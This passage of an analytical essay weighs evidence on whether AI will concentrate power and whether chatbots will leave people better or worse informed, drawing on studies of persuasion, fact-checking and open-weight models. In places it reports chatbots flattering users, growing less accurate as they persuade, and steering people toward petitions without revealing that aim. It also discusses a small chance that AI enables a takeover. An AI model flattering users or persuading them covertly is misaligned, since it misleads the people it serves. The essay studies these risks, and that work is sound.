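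Oil states offer a partial test, since their governments also get much of their money without taxing wages. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011), which followed countries over many decades, found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Norway was an established democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, which is encouraging for countries with strong institutions. Oil states still need people to do most other work, though, and a country with very capable AI might not.

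*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption is an important weakness because mass unemployment or a loss of political rights could provoke strikes, new laws or a financial crisis, any of which might slow AI before people lost the power to object.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

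*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most careful evidence on AI and coercion. It combines records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts. When unrest in a district rose by one standard deviation, the local police and security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI the next quarter.

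Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but can't be controlled by the police. They predicted unrest from 18 weather measurements and from whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether the same favourable weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

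One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies also made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run districts. But the police did not buy AI at random, and the margin of error for the first estimate runs from almost no reduction to nearly half. Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not yet the main source of China's political stability.

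Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, early example of a state needing fewer people to control a crowd. The technology may also spread. Two years after winning a first contract from a district with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software than it otherwise would have, and such companies became three times as likely to start exporting.

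### Falling prices and downloadable models

The case that AI will disperse power starts with falling prices. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100,000 today would cost about $600 in two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even at 3-fold a year, the same work would cost about $11,000 in two years.

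Many companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that a closed model on public sale had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, puts it at about six months and says it has been stable for several years.

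These figures probably understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, was almost twice the gap on public ones. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured models by the length of the tasks they could complete. It found open models about 4.4 months behind, while the tasks that closed models could manage doubled in length every 5.5 months. The leader's advantage is then

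2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

so the best closed models could handle tasks 74 per cent longer. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to 1.1 months, the same lag would let the leader handle tasks 16 times as long. Two people can therefore agree that open models are four months behind and disagree about whether that prevents a monopoly. Mozilla, which favours open models, also found that their task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. The gap would close if that continued.

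The lag stays short partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In 2023 researchers at Stanford used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to train a small model called Alpaca for less than $600. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation helps followers keep up but rarely lets them overtake, and a company can prevent it by not giving outsiders access to its best model.

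Open weights also depend on a few rich companies continuing to publish them. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce the training data. Outsiders can use and adapt these models, but would struggle to build the next one. The largest models are expensive to run. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would fill the memory of at least 17 high-end gaming cards even after heavy compression. People with a single card can use smaller models that are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

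### Who would gain from wider access?

Cheap, capable open models would weaken the companies that sell closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming and other work that has made Anthropic so much money. If open models stay nearly as good for a fraction of the price, profits from selling AI could collapse, much as they do for makers of any product that rivals can match. Users would gain independence as well as lower prices. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that organisations can run open models without sending data back to the developer.

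Expert help may also reach people who could never afford it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped the least experienced customer service agents most. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, an experiment with Kenyan small businesses by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, found no average benefit from an AI adviser. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, while those doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. Giving everyone the same tool could therefore widen existing gaps.

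Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is a prominent supporter of open models, but he doesn't forecast that power will disperse by itself. According to Mahasenan's *Vitalik Urges Decentralization to Protect Freedom* (2026), he argued in his essay "Balance of Power" that economies of scale now overwhelm the old checks on dominance. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* adds that he fears the state and uncontrolled civil society as well as corporations.

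In December 2026 Buterin attacked a proposal called Plan C, under which a supposedly safe company would build a decisive lead, halt its rivals worldwide and share the gains later. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports his objection that several companies might try to be the trusted one and end up racing each other. He would rather spread defensive tools widely and split the weights of powerful models between countries, so that no single organisation controls a complete set. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that on 5 December he again recommended public access to models, along with international oversight. He sees open weights as a way to prevent the concentration of power he otherwise expects.

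Better access to AI gives people more power only in some situations. A tenant who gets free, accurate advice about an illegal eviction is better off even if the landlord has a better model, because the law is the same for both. In a contest, though, the advantage goes to whoever has more. If one candidate spends $10 million on AI-written campaign messages, another spends $1 million, and the price falls 13-fold, both can send 13 times as many messages, but the first still sends ten times as many as the second. Falling prices are therefore much stronger evidence that AI will help people run their own lives than that it will help them resist someone with more chips.

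### Is AI a cheap weapon or a costly one?

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell argued that expensive weapons such as tanks and bombers strengthen despots, while a cheap, simple weapon such as the rifle "gives claws to the weak" as long as nothing can counter it. He expected the atom bomb to leave two or three giant states dividing the world between them and to make the position of subject peoples more hopeless.

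Orwell was right that the bomb would be too expensive for all but a few governments, but wrong that it would leave subject peoples unable to revolt. Dozens of colonies became independent over the next 30 years, and Vietnamese forces outlasted the nuclear-armed United States with much cheaper weapons. The bomb didn't decide these conflicts because a weapon that destroys cities is no use for policing villages. Orwell's rule that expensive weapons concentrate power works only if we also consider what a weapon can be used for.

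AI is costly to create but cheap to copy. In hacking, it is starting to resemble Orwell's rifle, a simple weapon that helps the weak as long as there is no answer to it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders can answer by using better models to find flaws first. GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at such work, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That head start may be shrinking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's estimate of the lag has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7.

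AI surveillance tends to favor states. Facial recognition in China works best with thousands of expensive cameras, official photographs of millions of people and police who can make arrests. A dissident can download the software but can't get the rest. Drones favor states less clearly. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small, cheap drones to attack bombers at Russian airbases, but a long war uses up millions of drones, and states can make more of them than rebels can. AI may therefore concentrate the power to govern, which depends on expensive systems, even as cheap AI lets more people do damage.

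### What earlier errors suggest

Most of the clear errors about computers, the internet and power were forecasts that power would disperse, such as Malone and Laubacher's on small firms and Barlow's and Clinton's on censorship. The errors in forecasts that power would concentrate were less clear. Computers did centralise some organisations but not others, and Orwell's forecast about the bomb was only partly wrong. This is only a weak reason to distrust claims that open technology will disperse power, because it rests on a handful of famous forecasts.

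Those errors arose because free publishing made attention scarce. If capable models become nearly free, the scarce things are likely to be chips, electricity, private data and customers' trust, and large companies and states already have more of all of these. The comparison with the internet is weaker for coercion. The internet never replaced soldiers or police, so history gives little guidance on whether AI's effect on coercion will concentrate or disperse power.

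### A small chance of a seizure of power

The average effect can hide the most important risk. Suppose there is a 97 per cent chance that AI reduces the strongest group's share of power by two percentage points, and a 3 per cent chance that one group uses AI to take over and raises its share by 60 points. The average change is

0.97 × (−2) + 0.03 × 60 = −0.14

A forecast that AI disperses power slightly on average could be correct and still overlook the risk of a takeover. People can correct most shifts in power through elections, courts and new laws, but a successful takeover might remove all three. A 1 per cent chance of a takeover each year would add up to a 26 per cent chance over 30 years.

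Both sides can appeal to such risks. Supporters of Plan C could warn that a dictator or terrorist might get powerful AI first, while Buterin could warn that the trusted company might itself become the dictator. Measures that reduce one danger without adding to the other are easier to justify. For example, governments could have outsiders check military AI for secret loyalties, require several officials to approve its orders, and give courts and parliaments AI as good as the president's.

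### Forecasts and what would change them

These are rough judgements about 2035. The first two rows are relative to 2026, and the rest are relative to a world without further progress in AI.

| Outcome by 2035 | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of organisations able to build a leading model | Lower | 60% |
| Lag between the best closed and open-weight models | Longer | 55% |
| Largest companies' share of corporate wealth | Higher | 70% |
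| Control over citizens by governments that don't face free elections | Greater | 75% |
| Control over citizens by democratic governments | Greater | 55% |

Confidence is highest in the forecast for undemocratic governments because they already buy the technology, the best study found that it works, and their opponents can't easily copy it. In democracies, courts, newspapers and voters may or may not restrict the same tools. The chance that a small group uses AI to seize control of a major country by 2035 is probably a few per cent, but there is no record of comparable cases from which to estimate a precise figure.

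Several observations would shift these estimates towards concentration:

- Leading companies keep their best models for their own use for a year or more.
- The main publishers of open weights stop releasing them, or the lag grows beyond a year.
- An army or police force automates so much of its work that a mass refusal by its staff would no longer stop it.
- Taxes on wages fall sharply as a share of government revenue, and governments cut services or voting rights as they do.

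Others would shift them towards dispersal:

- Open models keep within three months of the best on private tests, even as AI improves faster.
- Several countries, or groups of smaller ones, build leading models with their own chips.
- Studies like that of Beraja and colleagues find no effect of police AI on unrest elsewhere, or find that protesters have learned to avoid it.
- Legislatures require AI in the armed forces to refuse unlawful orders, and independent tests show that it does.

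## Will AI leave people better or worse informed?

An AI that can change people's beliefs could give its owner power, but it could also correct beliefs that are mistaken. People could become better informed by holding more accurate beliefs, agreeing more about basic facts, knowing whom to trust or reasoning better for themselves. A technology can improve one of these and damage another. Forecasts about earlier media are the closest reference class, since those media also changed where and from whom people got their information.

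### The telegraph, the telephone and radio

When engineers completed the first Atlantic telegraph cable in August 1858, one American newspaper called it "a civilizer and a peace maker". The cable failed after about three weeks. A lasting cable followed in 1866, but France and Prussia still went to war in 1870.

The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi made a bolder forecast in an interview, *Marconi's Plans for the World* (Narodny, 1912). He said the wireless era would "make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". The First World War began less than two years later. But Marconi used "wireless era" to mean an age in which governments would send power, heat and light, as well as messages, without wires, and that age never arrived.

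John J. Carty, the chief engineer of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, argued that people who can't communicate freely become suspicious and jealous and go to war, so a worldwide telephone system would lead to "a common brotherhood of man" (Carty, in *World-Telephone to Level All Barriers and Bring Common Brotherhood of Man*). In February 1920 he told an audience in Washington that such a system would come within "a comparatively few years" and end war, according to the Washington Herald's *Wireless Talk Over World Will Bring Universal Peace, Telephone Expert Predicts* (1920).

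War didn't end, but Carty got the sign wrong only if the telephone caused more war than there would otherwise have been, and nobody can show that. Few people could afford an international call by 1939, so it had hardly had a chance to make nations understand each other. The verdict on the telephone's effect on war is "undecidable".

Radio is easier to judge because it reached millions of homes and researchers can compare places with good and bad reception. Maja Adena and colleagues found in 2015 that radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled the broadcasts. The effect reversed within weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor and taking them over. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar contrast in Rwanda, where broadcasters used radio to incite the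 genocide of 1994 and a radio soap opera later reduced prejudice between the groups involved. The verdict on radio is "mixed". Carty had assumed that people who could talk to each other would use the chance to understand each other.

### Trust and filter bubbles

In autumn 2004 the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University asked 1,286 internet experts about a statement that by 2014 the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and so "enhance trust in society". *The 2004 Survey* by Elon University reports that 39 per cent agreed, 20 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent challenged the statement. Elon University explains elsewhere that the researchers wrote it to start a discussion, so it was not their own forecast. The statement also combined two claims, and many experts accepted that networks would grow but doubted that trust would. The technology journalist Simson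 Garfinkel expected "more hardening of radical views, rather than more trust".

Garfinkel was closer to the truth than the 39 per cent. About a third of Americans told the General Social Survey in the mid-1990s that most people could be trusted, and roughly the same share said so in 2014. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 articles on digital media and politics, and most of those that examined trust found that greater use of digital media went with lower trust in governments, the news media and other institutions. Most studies designed to identify causes found the same, although broadband access alone had no effect on trust between people. The forecast of more trust counts as wrong, more certainly for trust in institutions than for trust between people.

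The review found different directions for other outcomes:

| Outcome | Usual direction with more use of digital media |
|---|---|
| Political participation | Higher |
| Political knowledge | Higher, with many exceptions |
| Variety of news people see | Higher in most studies |
| Trust in institutions | Lower |
| Polarisation, hate and support for populists | Higher |
| Exposure to misinformation | Higher |

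The direction also varied by country. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found most of the effects they counted as good for democracy in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and most of the harmful ones in Europe and the United States. Even the same change, such as a loss of trust in government, can be good in one country and bad in another, since people who stop trusting a dishonest government are better informed.

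Only 24 of the articles offered causal evidence. In the rest, distrust may have led people to spend more time online, rather than the reverse. The reported benefits may also be exaggerated. For outcomes such as participation, knowledge and trust, 76 per cent of the effects were beneficial in studies with unpublished data, compared with 58 per cent in studies with published data.

Pessimists made mistakes too. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalised search results and news feeds would increasingly show people only what they already agreed with. Only 32 per cent of experts in the 2004 survey had agreed that people would use the internet to filter out opposing views, according to Pew Research Center's *Technology experts and scholars foresee a bigger role for the internet*.

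Research on filter bubbles finds different results for news and for friends. Several studies in the review found that social media and search engines gave people more varied news, but others consistently found that people online connected mainly with those who shared their politics. Hearing the other side does not always help. Seeing opposing opinions on Twitter made people more polarised in one experiment, while reading opposing news outlets on Facebook made them less hostile to the other party in another. In 2020 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed some 23,000 Facebook users about a third less like-minded content for three months, and found no measurable change in their political attitudes. The verdict on filter bubbles is "mixed" because people did sort themselves into like-minded groups, but algorithms did not cut most of them off from other news.

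Experts had become much gloomier by 2020. When Pew Research Center and Elon University (2020) asked them about the decade to 2030, 49 per cent expected technology to weaken democracy and 33 per cent expected it to strengthen it. Much had happened since 2004 to justify the change, but the change also suggests that such forecasts partly reflect the mood of the time.

### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

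Many people feared that AI-generated recordings and images would decide the 2024 elections. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in June 2023 that the elections would be "a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI content. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in October 2023 that such fears were overblown. They argued that people already had access to far more misinformation than they wanted, so making it easier to produce would not make them consume much more.

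Simon and his colleagues were right about 2024. Some people did use AI to deceive voters. In January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary, which he still won. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

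The pessimists probably had the sign right, since deepfakes must have deceived some voters, but they greatly overestimated the size of the effect. They assumed that the supply of convincing lies limited how much deception occurred, when the limit was people's attention. However, the fakes of 2024 were cruder than those people can make now, so the forecast could still come true.

### What happens when people argue with an AI

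Unlike earlier media, chatbots can answer each person's objections. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to explain the results of experiments they had published in *Science* in 2024. About 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4, which tried to change their mind. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the fall lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

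The new experiments, with 2,193 people, removed one possible cause at a time. The AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs changed little when it wrote half as much, when participants knew it was trying to persuade them, or when it sent a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments. Costello and colleagues conclude that conspiracy beliefs fell mainly because the AI supplied relevant evidence, and that a person with the same evidence might do as well.

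This is encouraging, because many psychologists had thought that committed believers ignored evidence. But participants were paid to take part, and the AI was arguing for the truth in most of the conversations, while an AI can use the same method to argue for anything.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told the models which side to argue and compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group. The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. About 40 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

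Personal information about the participants added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by targeting individual weaknesses. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a bigger increase than telling it to use stories or appeal to people's moral values.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions:

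| Per conversation | Average | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. Someone who talked to the most persuasive AI would hear three times as many true claims as in an average conversation and seven times as many false ones, so they would know more but also be more misinformed.

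The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to make 22 claims for one side of an argument probably runs out of good ones. If so, developers could make persuasive AI more accurate without making it less persuasive, but someone who only wants to persuade people has little reason to do so.

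Hause Lin, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and others tested whether AI could persuade voters during election campaigns. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and similar experiments took place in Canada and Poland in 2025 (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). About six minutes of conversation with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). The effect was larger on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, where support rose by nearly 15 points among people who had been sceptical of it (Petrova, *AI can change political opinions*, 2025). About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence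 dialogues*.

In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025) call this concerning in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Telling chatbots to stick to facts is therefore not enough to make them equally accurate for both sides.

Evidence is mixed on whether warnings help people resist AI persuasion. Costello and colleagues found that the AI still weakened people's conspiracy beliefs when they were told its aim, and Lin's participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from a general warning before the conversation. A warning might help more when the AI's case is weak, which is when protection would be most useful.

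AI can also be used to bring people together. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot that represented a political group. Each of these studies shows that conversations with AI can change beliefs, but the direction depends on what the AI's operator wants, much as the effect of German radio depended on who controlled it.

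### Chatbots as a source of news

Most people use chatbots to find something out, so the accuracy of ordinary answers matters more than how a model behaves when told to persuade. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from the same day's BBC reporting in six languages, and each had five possible answers.

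Four of the six chatbots got more than 90 per cent right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6 per cent. GPT-5 scored 85 per cent. The best systems in earlier tests of this kind scored about 70 to 80 per cent. Without the five options to choose from, the chatbots scored about 16 or 17 per cent lower on average. BBC reports are also unusually easy to find online, so scores on reports from smaller outlets would probably be lower.

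The chatbots were 79 per cent accurate in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. They could write good Hindi but often searched in the wrong places, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Across all languages, more than 70 per cent of errors came from failing to find the right source. Chatbots may therefore improve an English speaker's knowledge of current events more than a Hindi speaker's.

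A mistaken question caused much more trouble. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in the question, models that had scored 88 to 96 per cent fell to between 19 and 70 per cent. The worst accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time when the question is sound and 40 per cent when it contains a mistake. Then

accuracy = 95% × (1 − m) + 40% × m

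where *m* is the share of the user's questions that contain a mistake. Somebody who gets one question in 20 wrong receives correct answers 92 per cent of the time, while somebody who gets half of them wrong receives only 67.5 per cent. Chatbots may therefore help least the people who are already most misinformed. Newer models may be better at spotting false premises, but people will also ask them harder questions.

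### Chatbots as fact-checkers

On the social network X, users can ask the chatbots Grok and Perplexity whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million such requests in English between February and September 2025.

Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9 per cent of the time, according to *Fact-check?* (2026), and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 per cent of the time. Grok therefore disagreed with the professionals about as often as they disagreed among themselves. Many of the posts were hard to judge, so the 42 per cent of cases where Grok and a fact-checker disagreed can't all be counted as Grok's errors.

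Grok is worse at fact-checking when events move quickly. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its difficulties in June 2025, when AI-generated footage of air strikes was circulating. People turn to a fact-checker most at such times, when reliable reports are scarce.

A correct verdict doesn't necessarily improve people's beliefs either. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which an AI identified 90 per cent of false headlines, but readers who saw its verdicts did not become significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when the AI wrongly called them false, and believed false ones more when it was unsure.

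More recent results are slightly better. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment in three countries in which talking to a chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile. The chatbot also made people less willing to share false claims, but a page of text or a list of links did so almost as well.

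AI fact-checks could replace other corrections or add to them. *Asking Grok* (2026), based on 169,137 exchanges, compares Grok with Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write and rate together. People mostly asked Grok about posts that had no note, which suggests that Grok adds to the notes. But users submitted far fewer notes after Grok launched on X in March 2025, which suggests that some used it as a replacement. If Grok replaces notes, fewer people may see a correction even if Grok's answers are just as good, because a note appears under the post for everyone to see and few people see any one of Grok's replies.

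### Will chatbots spread expert opinion?

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots could reverse part of what social media did to public debate. Social media let anyone reach a large audience without an editor's approval, which helped people who disagreed with experts. Chatbots learn from a vast amount of expert writing, and the companies that sell them want answers customers can rely on. Chatbots can therefore bring something close to expert opinion to people who would never read a scientific paper, in plain words and without condescension.

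The evidence on what chatbots tell people mostly supports him. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested how several chatbots responded to questions about conspiracy theories. They usually identified the theory as a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. The main exception was Grok, especially in its "Fun Mode". Costello and colleagues' experiments show that such facts can change minds.

When answers are easier to get, people also ask more questions. Someone who used to look up a medical term once a month may now ask about every test result. This scale effect could matter more than small differences in accuracy between a chatbot and a search engine, because many of the new questions would otherwise have gone unanswered.

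Only 3 to 4 per cent of the chatbot conversations in two large collections are about politics, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share is higher in countries with less media freedom, where chatbots may replace sources that are hard to reach. The review of digital media found the most encouraging effects in similar places.

Williams's argument depends on people using chatbots that follow the experts, but they can choose others. People who ask Grok to check posts are more often Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats. Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats also reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok. If the two parties' supporters end up using different chatbots, AI could spread two sets of opinions. A chatbot that follows the experts will also misinform people when the expert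 consensus is wrong.

### Flattery, persuasion and fabricated evidence

Companies have a reason to make chatbots agreeable as well as accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Users who received flattering answers about a personal dispute became more convinced that they were right. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more, so competition for customers could make the problem worse.

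Chatbots tend both to flatter users and to repeat expert opinion, and these tendencies conflict when a user disagrees with the experts. Most chatbots will contradict a user who says vaccines cause autism. But no expert consensus stops them from agreeing with a user who thinks their business plan is sound or their sister behaved unfairly. AI could therefore make people's beliefs about science more accurate and their beliefs about their own lives less accurate.

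Persuasion on a large scale is a danger mainly if people already use the AI for something else. Suppose a six-minute conversation moves opponents by 4 points and a third of this lasts until election day. If a campaign gets 3 per cent of its opponents to talk to its chatbot, their average opinion moves by

4 × ⅓ × 3% = 0.04 points

Few people would choose to spend six minutes arguing with a campaign. But if half the population already used a popular assistant and its owner quietly gave it the campaign's aim, average opinion would move by 0.67 points, which could matter in a close election. These figures are changes in opinion on a 100-point scale, not votes, though AI may affect behaviour too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which models tried to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim.

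Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model, which could run on a laptop, to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so persuasive AI isn't limited to the companies that own large models. But anyone who uses such a model still has to get people to talk to it.

Better fakes could do more harm by making people doubt real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was made with AI. People who become equally suspicious of all pictures will believe fewer fakes but also fewer genuine pictures, and they will be no better at telling them apart.

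Reliance on a few providers also lets one mistake or instruction reach millions of people. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Suppose five friends look up the same fact, each in a different source that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the friends are wrong is less than 1 per cent. If they all get the same answer from one chatbot with the same error rate, the chance is 10 per cent, and comparing answers will not reveal the mistake.

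For now, chatbots differ enough to limit the danger of shared errors. Suzgun and colleagues found that they drew on noticeably different sources for the same news. But two people who ask about the same event may then learn different things without knowing it, so more variety between providers also makes shared knowledge harder to maintain.

### What short experiments miss

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and measured beliefs soon afterwards. They show the direct effect of a conversation fairly well. The long-run effect also depends on which conversations people choose to have, how news organisations respond and whether people keep practising skills that AI can replace.

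In the experiments, researchers chose the subject and often the side that the AI would take. At home, someone who believes a conspiracy theory may never ask a chatbot about it, or may ask for help defending it. If only a tenth of believers discuss the theory with an AI that challenges it, a 20 per cent fall in their confidence is an average fall of 2 per cent across all believers. That effect could easily be outweighed by chatbots flattering users in other conversations.

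AI's effect on news organisations may be the biggest reason it could leave people worse informed rather than better. Chatbots rely on journalists' reporting to answer questions about events. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 89–97 per cent to 51–61 per cent. But people who get their answer from an AI have less reason to visit the newspaper that supplied it. In browsing data that Pew published in July 2025, Google users clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits when they saw an AI summary and in 15 per cent when they didn't.

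Suppose people know the correct answer to 80 per cent of questions about their town, and a chatbot raises this to 90 per cent. Then the local newspaper loses readers and stops covering some subjects, on which people now know only 30 per cent of the answers. If *u* is the share of subjects without coverage,

share of correct answers = 90% × (1 − u) + 30% × u

People end up worse informed once *u* exceeds one-sixth. An experiment that gave people a chatbot for a week would show only the improvement, because the newspaper would still be publishing. However, local newspapers were closing long before ChatGPT, and chatbot companies could prevent some of the harm by paying for reporting.

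The effect on skill can also reverse when people lose access to the AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 as an aid for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students who practised without AI, but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam that nobody could use it for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic without leaving people worse at most jobs, so losing a skill may not matter while the tool is available, though people still need to be able to judge whether the tool is right.

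### Verdicts by outcome

The table compares rich countries in 2035 with how they would be without AI chatbots and AI-generated media. It separates what people can find out with AI from what they believe about public affairs, because most people could already look up far more than they did.

| Outcome by 2035 | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers people can get to factual questions | Higher | 80% |
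| Accuracy of people's beliefs about public affairs | Higher | 60% |
| Agreement on basic facts between political opponents | No clear direction | – |
| Trust in news organisations and public institutions | Lower | 60% |
| Skill at reasoning without AI | Lower | 65% |

The first forecast is the safest because chatbots already answer most well-formed questions correctly and developers keep improving them. The second is less certain because people may not ask, may ask questions based on false premises, or may lose the reporting that chatbots rely on. Digital media tended to increase political knowledge, which slightly favours forecasting a rise, but it also increased exposure to misinformation.

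Most chatbots correct the same falsehoods, which should bring opponents closer to agreement. Partisan chatbots would push them apart, and nobody knows how many people will choose one.

The forecast for trust is based on the record of digital media and on the doubt that convincing fakes create. It could be wrong if Williams is right that people will trust experts more after a chatbot explains the experts' reasons. The forecast for reasoning is based mostly on studies of students, who may not be typical, and teachers could change the result by using AI that makes students do the work themselves.

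An experiment could give some people free access to a good chatbot for a year, then test what they know with and without it. This would help with the second and last rows. It couldn't measure the effect on newspapers, which depends on what everyone else reads. To measure that, researchers would need to compare towns or countries where chatbots quickly replaced news sites to similar ones where they didn't, as Adena and colleagues did with German radio.
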